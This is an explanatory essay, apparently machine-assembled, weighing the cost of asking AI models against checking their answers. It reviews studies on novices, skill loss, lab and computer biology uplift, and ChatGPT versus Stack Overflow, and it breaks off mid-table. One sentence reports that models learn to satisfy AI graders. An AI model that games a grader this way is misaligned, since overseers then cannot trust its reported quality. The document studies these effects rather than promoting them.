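The experienced person asks the same model the same question in both rows, and only the check differs. For that person, asking no longer saves time on average once m exceeds about 0.35. A slower check can save time overall. If 20 more minutes of checking cut m from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected time falls from 76 minutes to 52.8.

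The rule also permits more than "only where answers can be checked" would. If the experienced person needs a throwaway script and a mistake would waste only an hour, asking a model takes an average of 22 minutes, including time lost to mistakes, even if no wrong suggestion is caught.

Software engineers already reason in a similar way. *I still care about the code* (2025), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, bases the decision on the impact of a failure, its probability and the likelihood of catching it, which correspond to L, 1 − p and 1 − m. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) uses similar quantities in an economic model. In its numerical example, a hallucinated answer costs low-stakes users 1.5 and high-stakes users 10. A cheap model that hallucinates 20% of the time, combined with more checking, gives the best overall result until high-stakes users make up about 26% of the market.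 Beyond that, a more expensive model that hallucinates 13% of the time is better.

### Newcomers gain most and check worst

People new to a field have the most to gain from asking a model, because finding the answer themselves takes so long. In the table, the newcomer with a moderate loss saves 200 minutes by asking, while the experienced person with a good check saves about 27. But newcomers are also the worst at spotting a wrong answer, and when a mistake is serious enough, this outweighs the time saved. With a loss of 5,000 minutes, the newcomer is 240 minutes worse off by asking. Newcomers may also not know how serious a mistake would be. A manager who has never heard of a legal minimum rest period can't tell that a rota breaking it is a more serious mistake than one that shares weekends unfairly.

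The rule assumes that a person's own search never goes wrong, which overstates a newcomer's reliability. If e is the chance that they reach a wrong answer on their own and don't notice, S + eL replaces S on both sides of the rule, to include the expected loss from those errors. For the newcomer facing the heavy loss, asking is worthwhile again once e exceeds about 5%. Somebody who misses half of a model's errors could easily pick a bad answer from a forum that often, so the case against asking is weaker than the table suggests.

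A better check helps more. If the same newcomer cuts m from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected total falls from 540 minutes to 164, so asking the model is still worthwhile if the better check adds less than 136 minutes. The manager might spend an hour of that time with somebody who has built rotas before, who can probably review a finished rota much faster than make one.

*ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* warns that users can't tell when a model is wrong unless they already know the answer. This is true where the only check is the user's own judgement, but it is too strong as a general claim, since the manager can count shifts without knowing anything about constraint solving.

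Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that by August 2026, a website collecting about a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. In several cases, the submitters said they weren't qualified to verify the proofs. Others said they had no time to check, so the work falls to volunteers. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

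### Which checks are strongest

A strong check lets few wrong candidates through. Common checks, roughly from strongest to weakest, are a formal proof, a test suite, a measurement, the documentation, a second model and one's own impression. The order assumes people carry out each check properly, because a careful measurement is better than a careless test suite.

Lean can verify a formal proof of the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that a model that counts zero as a natural number could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Formal proofs have also taken more work than ordinary ones. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that they took five to ten times as much, though in August Tao wrote that AI had sped up the process significantly in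 many cases.

A test suite runs a program on cases with known answers, so it misses faults in cases that nobody included. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Willison says he has quickly regretted almost every time he let automated tests replace testing by hand.

Physical tests can miss a fault by chance. Suppose that a model suggests a new treatment for an alloy, and that one treated part in ten still cracks. The probability that ten test parts all survive is 0.9¹⁰, so m is about 0.35. To get m below 0.05, the engineer has to test 29 parts.

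Documentation can confirm that a setting or package exists, which exposes many hallucinations. It can't confirm that the setting or package will solve the problem. The documentation also has to be independent of the model. Tao helped start an effort to record what AI research tools had found, or failed to find, in the literature on open problems. The tools then treated those records as authoritative, which made them worse at finding anything new.

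A second model is a weaker check than it seems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested model reviews of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material, each in a fresh session, caught 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. This wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options, random errors would coincide only a third of the time. Tao would use AI graders as an extra filter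 at best, because models learn to satisfy the grader.

A user's own impression is the weakest check on a model's work. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an experiment by the research group METR in which developers using AI tools believed they were working 20% faster but were 19% slower. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment still shows that developers can misjudge their own work.

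### Questions with no cheap check

The middle view helps least where checking is slow. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that following somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. In that case c is at least as large as S, so asking the model cannot bring a net benefit. Other answers take longer to check than to propose. Anybody can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

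According to a theoretical analysis in *NOVA* (2026), when checking proposals takes far more resources than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people can check. Making proposals cheaper doesn't remove that limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will keep falling while the cost of verifying it rises, and that businesses will use unverified output instead of slowing down.

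Preparation makes some checks quicker. Wei gives the example of test cases, which can be written in advance and then used to judge any number of solutions quickly. If the manager spends an hour writing spreadsheet formulas that test a fortnightly rota, that works out at just over two minutes per rota over a year. Program search depends on this kind of preparation because a scorer has to judge every candidate. The manager can instead reduce the loss from a wrong answer, for example by trying a scheduling service for a month before signing a year's contract.

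But no preparation will show in advance which service the clinic will be happiest with in three years. A strict version of the middle view would send the manager back to web searches and colleagues, whose advice is no easier to check. If neither source allows a check, m is 1 and asking pays when

c + (1 − p)L < S + eL

If the model is wrong no more often than the manager's own search, and asking it is quicker, asking is the better choice even though nobody can check the answer. The strict version is right only if people's own searches are more reliable on such questions, which would have to be tested.

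### Checks that people skip

The rule also assumes that people carry out the check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question said that they check AI output at least some of the time, but this includes people who check only occasionally, and people may overstate good habits. Knowledge workers in an earlier survey, which the paper cites, said that lack of time limited their critical thinking. *Emerging trends* describes an early classroom case in which students handed in essays full of misinformation even after considerable class discussion of hallucinations. It concludes that fact-checking is "too much trouble".

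People also choose poorly which answers to check. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no sign of the model's uncertainty were not detectably more likely to check its wrong answers than its right ones. When a score showed how uncertain each answer was, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, which still left about half of the wrong answers unsearched.

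Skipping a check can make sense for the person who skips it if others bear the loss. Suppose that the experienced person from the earlier example, who has the good check, spends 2 of the 10 minutes asking, and that colleagues bear 540 of the 600 minutes lost to a mistake. On average, this person then loses 22 minutes with the check and 14 without it, but everybody together loses 32.8 minutes with the check and 122 without it. Willison complains about junior engineers who send colleagues huge untested changes and leave the reviewers to find the faults. Penalties can shift the loss back to the person who skips the check. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have punished those who filed invented citations.

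Bender argues that people check a system less when it is reliable. Willison (2026), a careful programmer, admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviews every line a model writes, even for software that other people depend on. He treats the model like another team in a large company, whose code he would read only if something went wrong, and he worries that each success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

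Whether he is right to stop reviewing depends on how much time a wrong answer would waste. Suppose that a model is right 99% of the time and that a check, which takes ten minutes including the asking, catches nine errors in ten. For the newcomer, who would lose 5,000 minutes to a wrong answer, asking without checking takes 52 minutes on average, including time lost to errors, and asking with the check takes less than 18. If a wrong answer would waste only 600 minutes, the averages are 8 minutes without the check and about 13 with it, so skipping the review may well save time on routine code of the kind Willison describes.

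## Whether models help people in fields they do not know

In theory, people new to a field have the most to gain from asking a model, but they are also the most likely to accept a wrong answer. Several research teams have tested what happens in practice by giving people unfamiliar tasks and letting only some of them use a model. Models usually helped with tasks that people could finish on a computer, but helped much less with laboratory work. People who relied heavily on a model also tended to learn less.

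### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave two small coding jobs to 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. The developers used Trio to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both jobs. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

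Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25. If the assistant made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time, so the trial did not establish that the assistant saved time. The time limit may hide some of the benefit, though, because four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second job, while everyone with it finished.

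The quiz results were clearer. The assistant group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). That is a gap of 17 percentage points, so the assistant group scored about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Shen and Tamkin describe it. (They also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points and doesn't quite match the averages.) The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the jobs, against one for people with it, and Shen and Tamkin think people without it learned to debug by fixing those errors.

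These people were new to Trio but not to programming. Of the 52, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior". The clinic manager, who knows neither Python nor constraint solving, may have more in common with the 20 people in the last pilot study. Several pilot participants without the assistant got stuck on ordinary Python. Only 60% of that group finished, compared with 90% of the group with the assistant, which was also significantly faster. For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin added hints about the Python that had caused trouble, and most of the time saving disappeared. An assistant may therefore save more time for people who lack more of the background, although a pilot of 20 people is weak evidence.

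Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
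| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as people with no assistant, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The higher-scoring half was no slower, taking about 23 minutes against 24. People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix faults took the longest and learned the least.

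These numbers don't prove that asking for explanations causes learning, as Anthropic acknowledges. People chose how to work, and a developer who already partly understood the subject might be more inclined to ask about concepts. The 86% comes from two people. Still, one comparison suggests that thinking mattered more than typing. People who copied out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better on the quiz.

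### Doing the work without learning it

In a larger trial, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*) gave 573 consultants data-science problems outside their skills. The team chose problems that ChatGPT could not solve on its own. Consultants given ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored higher on three tasks than those without it, but lower than professional data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which supports the body only while a person wears it.

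For a one-off task, a working solution may be all anyone needs. A manager who wants one valid rota for the Christmas holidays has little reason to learn constraint solving. But if the manager expects to change the script that generates the rota every month, somebody has to understand it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer-science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, and those among them who knew little about web programming built sites as accurate as their more knowledgeable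 classmates' sites.

The students then answered questions about their own code without being able to look at it. Those who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large gap by the usual conventions. Everyone then added features to their own site with only the limited chatbot to help. Students from the agent group started from better code but did not do much better, and they did worse after adjustment for how well their first version had worked. The agent had made up for a weak background while students were building the site, but their background still mattered when they had to understand the code. Students who pasted in the instructions as prompts and automatically accepted every edit understood the least. Even so, students preferred the agents, which they found quick and easy to use.

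The chatbot group also had help from a model, so the trial cannot show what students would have learned alone. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to that comparison in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat model, without knowing that a test of understanding would follow. The researchers then planted faults in both programs. Participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves, and worked through it 20% faster. They had written the other program significantly faster with the model's help, but lost part of the time they had saved when they had to understand the code. The drop in understanding was clearest among people who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task. The researchers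 used a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, which they could run on their own machines, and switched off its reasoning mode.

Studies in schools and universities show a similar pattern, with one exception. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review published in May 2026, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without the tutor they scored 17% lower than students who never had it. The review also covers a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile.

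Students may not use an AI tutor as a tutor, even when it is built into their course. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the course's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. This suggests that students replaced other learning activities with the tutor, or did less overall.

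On the other side, OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an August 2026 trial with more than 1,000 students, run with researchers from Bocconi University. ChatGPT helped students close an expertise gap on a realistic assignment, and training in causal reasoning improved their work in a different way. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but it doesn't contradict the others, because people can do better work with a model's help and still do worse once the help is gone.

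### Novices in a laboratory

All of this work took place on a screen, where a wrong answer does little harm and a second attempt takes minutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, prompted by concern that models might help untrained people to do dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks in 39 sessions of four hours each. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants received objectives and safety training, but no instructions on how to do the work.

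Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed a sequence of three core tasks, the trial's main measure. So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%.

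The models seemed to help more with partial progress. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

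A model can help people get further through a job without many more of them finishing it. Suppose that half of a group reaches the last stage and a tenth of those complete it, so 5% finish. If a model gets three-quarters of the group to the last stage but does not help with that stage, 7.5% finish. In a group of 77, that is about six people instead of four, and a trial would have little chance of detecting the difference.

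The models gave quick suggestions that were often wrong. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. Between the second and the eighth week, their belief that the models were helping fell, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

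People who used the models more were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, and all had four hours of training in using models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and they could not ask staff for technical help, so the trial did not compare models with help from a knowledgeable person in the lab.

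### Novices at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for biology done on a computer. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. Novices with access to several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87.

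Experts who used the internet but no models also answered questions from four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices sometimes failed to get the best answer out of a model, or saw it and chose another.

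The study has other weaknesses. Ten of the participants, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 mostly completed one task each. A few people found some of the questions posted online, and all participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. These weaknesses probably don't explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact figure uncertain.

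### Why the two results differ

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which text can only describe. That would explain why both groups liked YouTube.

The way people ask also matters. In the desk study, experts had already written the questions in precise technical terms, so a novice could pass them straight to a model. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something was wrong, guess what mattered and put it into words. This is the vocabulary problem again. A model that accepts plain descriptions reduces it, but a person who doesn't know that a detail is relevant will leave it out. The clinic manager may describe a rota problem well and still not mention the union agreement that rules out half of the solutions.

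Feedback is also messier in laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI says that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which existing tests may not capture because they are built around pictures selected for scientific papers.

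However, tacit knowledge explains less of the laboratory result than it first appeared to. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations with models to study a step that people could do entirely at a computer, choosing the right materials and method for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several options, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

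That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with the right materials. But more than half of the 60 had already gone wrong before manual skill mattered, on the kind of question where the desk study found models so useful.

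Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that the 2026 models do not, and coped much worse with badly worded questions. Both improvements should help novices more than experts, who can spot mistakes and word their questions well. A new trial would be needed to measure how much of the improvement carries over to laboratory work.

### Experienced developers on familiar ground

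If newcomers gain because they know so little, people who know a field well should gain less. The earlier research that Shen and Tamkin review mostly fits this prediction. In call centres, consulting, legal work and writing, the less experienced or less skilled workers tended to benefit most. An exception was a study that gave small-business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4, in which the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse. Owners cannot quickly check business advice, so those with the poorest judgement may have been the least able to tell good suggestions from bad.

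METR's trial in the first half of 2025 tested the other end of the range, developers who knew their work extremely well. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the details. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on established open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which in most cases meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, though the developers felt faster. A model can save little searching for people who already know where everything is. Shen and Tamkin add that developers may have become distracted while they waited for the AI to write code.

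In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

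A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold a few of the tasks on which it would save the most time. In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours unaided and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours unaided and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving will be only 5%.

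In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that this evidence suggests newer models cause "material acceleration", but in its fuller account it called the same data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The fuller account is the better guide. Other estimates are much higher but even harder to interpret. METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate that the agent made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. It described this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

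Comparing times also misses work that somebody would never have attempted alone. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would not have been worth the time before. This omission matters most in unfamiliar fields. Without a model, the clinic manager would not have written a scheduling script at all. In a survey between February and April, METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about speed and about how much more value they were creating with AI. However, people's reports of their own gains are weak evidence, as METR's first trial showed.

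### How old the models are

Most of these trials tested models that are now well behind the best available. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and both biology studies used models from mid-2025. Trials take a long time. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint (a paper posted before journal review) tested one that was three months old.

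The laboratory trial shows why the delay is hard to avoid. One of its organisers writes in an essay on METR's website (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every new model predict what people can actually do.

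Some studies of newer models lack a comparison group. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) observed ten experienced developers working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, on an application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen before. All ten used the model, so we can't tell how they would have done without it.

A better model should help where novices failed because the model gave them a wrong answer, as in much of the laboratory trial, so the 2025 results probably understate what a novice could do now. Better models are less likely to improve the results on learning. Shen and Tamkin's participants without an assistant seem to have learned by running into errors and fixing them, and a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves its user fewer to fix. Anthropic expects agents that do most of the coding to have a stronger effect on skills than the chat assistant in that trial, and the gap that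 Balepur and colleagues found between agent and chatbot users is consistent with this.

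## How model answers compare with search engines, forums and documentation

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a language model needs to know whether it would do better than search engines, manuals or other people. Researchers have compared them mainly on programming, and mostly with models from 2023. Forum answers were more accurate than ChatGPT's at the time, but people often got more done with a model than with a search engine.

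### ChatGPT against accepted answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The questions came from a March 2023 copy of the site's archive. About a third asked about a concept, a third how to do something, and a third why a program failed. Some were popular and others had hardly any views. The researchers checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against the answers the askers had accepted, and against documentation, tutorials and blog posts. This took about 216 hours.

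"Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?" reports that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. A single wrong statement was enough for an answer to count as incorrect, so an incorrect answer could still be useful. Some had only a few bad lines, while others were mostly wrong. For example, if an answer contains ten statements and each has a 7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 52% of answers will contain at least one error.

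The most common errors, in 54% of cases, were conceptual, which generally meant that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When one person asked why a web page didn't show its file-upload option, ChatGPT discussed file paths and how to locate a file on a computer, while the human answer was to give the page's upload field a suitable identifier. Factual errors appeared in 36% of cases and faulty code in 28%, and some answers had more than one kind of error. Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, which a computer reports straight away. Most involved wrong logic, or functions that did not exist or did not do what ChatGPT said.

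ChatGPT made errors in 45% of its answers to popular questions and 58% of its answers to unpopular ones. The rates were 47% for questions from before its release and 58% for newer ones. Kabir and colleagues think that ChatGPT's training data covered the popular and older topics better. If so, it was least reliable on questions where a web search would also have found the least.

The comparison favours the forum in one respect, because it uses accepted answers and many questions never get one. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) counted 578,115 questions in the months after ChatGPT's release, of which 157,187 (27%) had an accepted answer. Someone with a new question therefore had about a one-in-four chance of eventually getting an accepted answer on the forum, and perhaps a 48% chance of immediately getting an error-free one from ChatGPT. The two figures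 aren't strictly comparable, since an answer that nobody accepts can still be right, and questions with accepted answers may be easier.

Kabir and colleagues also showed 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers, one human and one from ChatGPT, without saying which was which. The participants had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each, and could run the code and search the web, but not Stack Overflow. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated it more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 out of 5. However, they failed to identify ChatGPT's incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said its clear, logical explanations had convinced them. People who knew the topic were not detectably better at spotting the errors.

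When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were drawn to errors, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions in this part of the study incorrectly. A random choice among its answers would have been wrong about 63% of the time, and with 12 participants the difference could easily be chance.

The 52% error rate is for one chatbot in 2023. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 fixed the same share of all the errors and introduced none, the rate would fall to about 37%. But they did not check GPT-4 on questions that GPT-3.5 had got right. They also asked each question only once, without follow-ups that might have cleared up some of the misunderstandings.

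### Error messages and unwritten conventions

The kind of problem affects which source works better. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, gave programming tasks to 23 students who could use ChatGPT and 21 who could use Stack Overflow. On algorithm exercises, the ChatGPT group averaged 38.7 points out of 100 and the Stack Overflow group 5.0. On a program that had to extract text from images using existing libraries, the ChatGPT group averaged 56.2 and the Stack Overflow group 27.4. But on debugging, the Stack Overflow group scored higher, with 84.2 to the ChatGPT group's 65.9. The ChatGPT group was clearly faster only on the algorithm exercises.

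The students with Stack Overflow did so badly on algorithms partly because the site had few questions that matched the exercises, which left them little to adapt. Debugging is different because a program that crashes often prints an error message, and the wording is much the same for everyone with the same fault. A person can paste the message into a search box and find where others have posted it, which removes the vocabulary problem. Liu and colleagues credit the forum's lead in debugging to its strength on explicit errors and its helpful links, but one of the two debugging tasks had only six participants, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

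Da Silva and colleagues gave Stack Overflow questions to GPT-3.5 and to LLaMA-2-7b, a small downloadable model from Meta. They measured how closely the wording of each reply matched the accepted answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and LLaMA 0.62. These scores are a poor measure of correctness. LLaMA scored 0.89 on a Java question with code that returned the wrong half of the data. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.10 when it correctly said that a reporting program could not do what the user wanted, because it also suggested alternatives.

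The researchers also asked the models to judge how similar in meaning the answers were. LLaMA rated 7.4% of them as having low similarity and ChatGPT 22.1%, compared with around 44% for people. The two models' ratings agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

Questions about frameworks and libraries made up 39.6% of those where ChatGPT's reply was furthest from the accepted answer, and 23.7% of those where it was closest. Questions about programming languages themselves made up 20.8% of the furthest group and 40.5% of the closest. Both models did well on standard features of popular libraries, and badly on obscure features and unwritten conventions known to experienced users. The text-extraction task that Liu and colleagues set relied on two widely used libraries, which may be why ChatGPT helped with it.

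Both models also did poorly on questions that depended on a linked page, since neither could open it. In one question, a user stayed logged in after logging out of a web application, and linked to the code they had copied. A person replied that the application used one name for the computer (localhost) and its server used another (127.0.0.1), so the browser treated them as different sites and did not store the login data properly. The models suggested checking the setup and the sign-out options.

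### Models against web search

A model can help people more than a search engine even when its answers are worse than a forum expert's, because searching takes effort and often fails. Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2023), in *In-IDE Generation-based Information Support with a Large Language Model*, built a tool that explained code inside the developer's code editor. The tool sent the code on the screen to GPT-3.5 along with the question, so the user did not have to describe the code.

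The researchers gave 32 people two unfamiliar Python programs to modify, one that drew charts and one that displayed three-dimensional shapes. Each person used the tool for one program and a search engine for the other, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers removed all comments from the code and kept technical terms out of the instructions. For example, they wrote "make the bunny…" instead of "transform the bunny…" because the library had a function called "transform". Participants therefore had to find the right word themselves, much as the clinic manager does.

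People completed significantly more subtasks with the tool. Nam and colleagues report a gain of 0.47 of a subtask, but their statistical model normally uses a log scale, in which case the figure means about 60% more subtasks (e^0.47 ≈ 1.6). The tool did not significantly change how long the subtasks took or scores on a quiz about the code. Participants found it more useful and easier to use than a search engine, and felt less rushed, but did not report significantly less mental effort or frustration.

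The gain was significant for professionals but not for students. The two estimates (0.57 and 0.29) are so imprecise that the gap between them could easily be chance, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the idea that beginners gain most.

The few direct comparisons with online search in the review by Mohamed and colleagues had mixed results. In an experiment with 24 people, ChatGPT and a code-completion tool both did better than web search on all five productivity measures, which included satisfaction and efficiency. A 2022 study of a tool meant to reduce programmers' need to visit Stack Overflow found no significant difference in speed or correctness. Studies this small can miss a moderate gain, so this result doesn't show that search is just as good.

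The review also covers how hard the work felt. Students who took a programming exam with Google's Bard reported less mental effort than those who used ordinary search engines. In another study, students using ChatGPT with GPT-4 found the work no less demanding overall than students with a web browser did, and were significantly more frustrated. A user who keeps getting wrong answers from a model may end up rewording the same question, whereas a failed search leaves other results to try. One of Nam's participants explained such a failure by saying they "just didn't word the question well".

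### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Experiments of this kind last an hour or two. A longer, unplanned test began on 31 March 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy and OpenAI cut off users there. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. Italian developers still had search engines, forums and manuals during the ban, so any change in their work should show what ChatGPT had been adding to those sources.

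*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared the public activity of developers in Italy on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with that of developers in France and Portugal. It covered 88,022 people over the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Its method, difference-in-differences, uses the other two countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. In an invented example, output falls from 100 to 95 in Italy and rises from 100 to 101.5 in France and Portugal. The estimated effect of the ban is then 0.95 ÷ 1.015 = 0.936, a fall of 6.4%.

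They also found a 6.4% fall in output, which they measured by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban. More experienced developers showed no significant change. The number of programming languages that people used for the first time fell by 8.4%, though the evidence for this is weaker.

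Bonabi and colleagues then asked which languages people had stopped taking up, looking only at developers with a middling length of experience.

| Type of language | Examples | Change during the ban | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Python, Java | +20% | Not significant |
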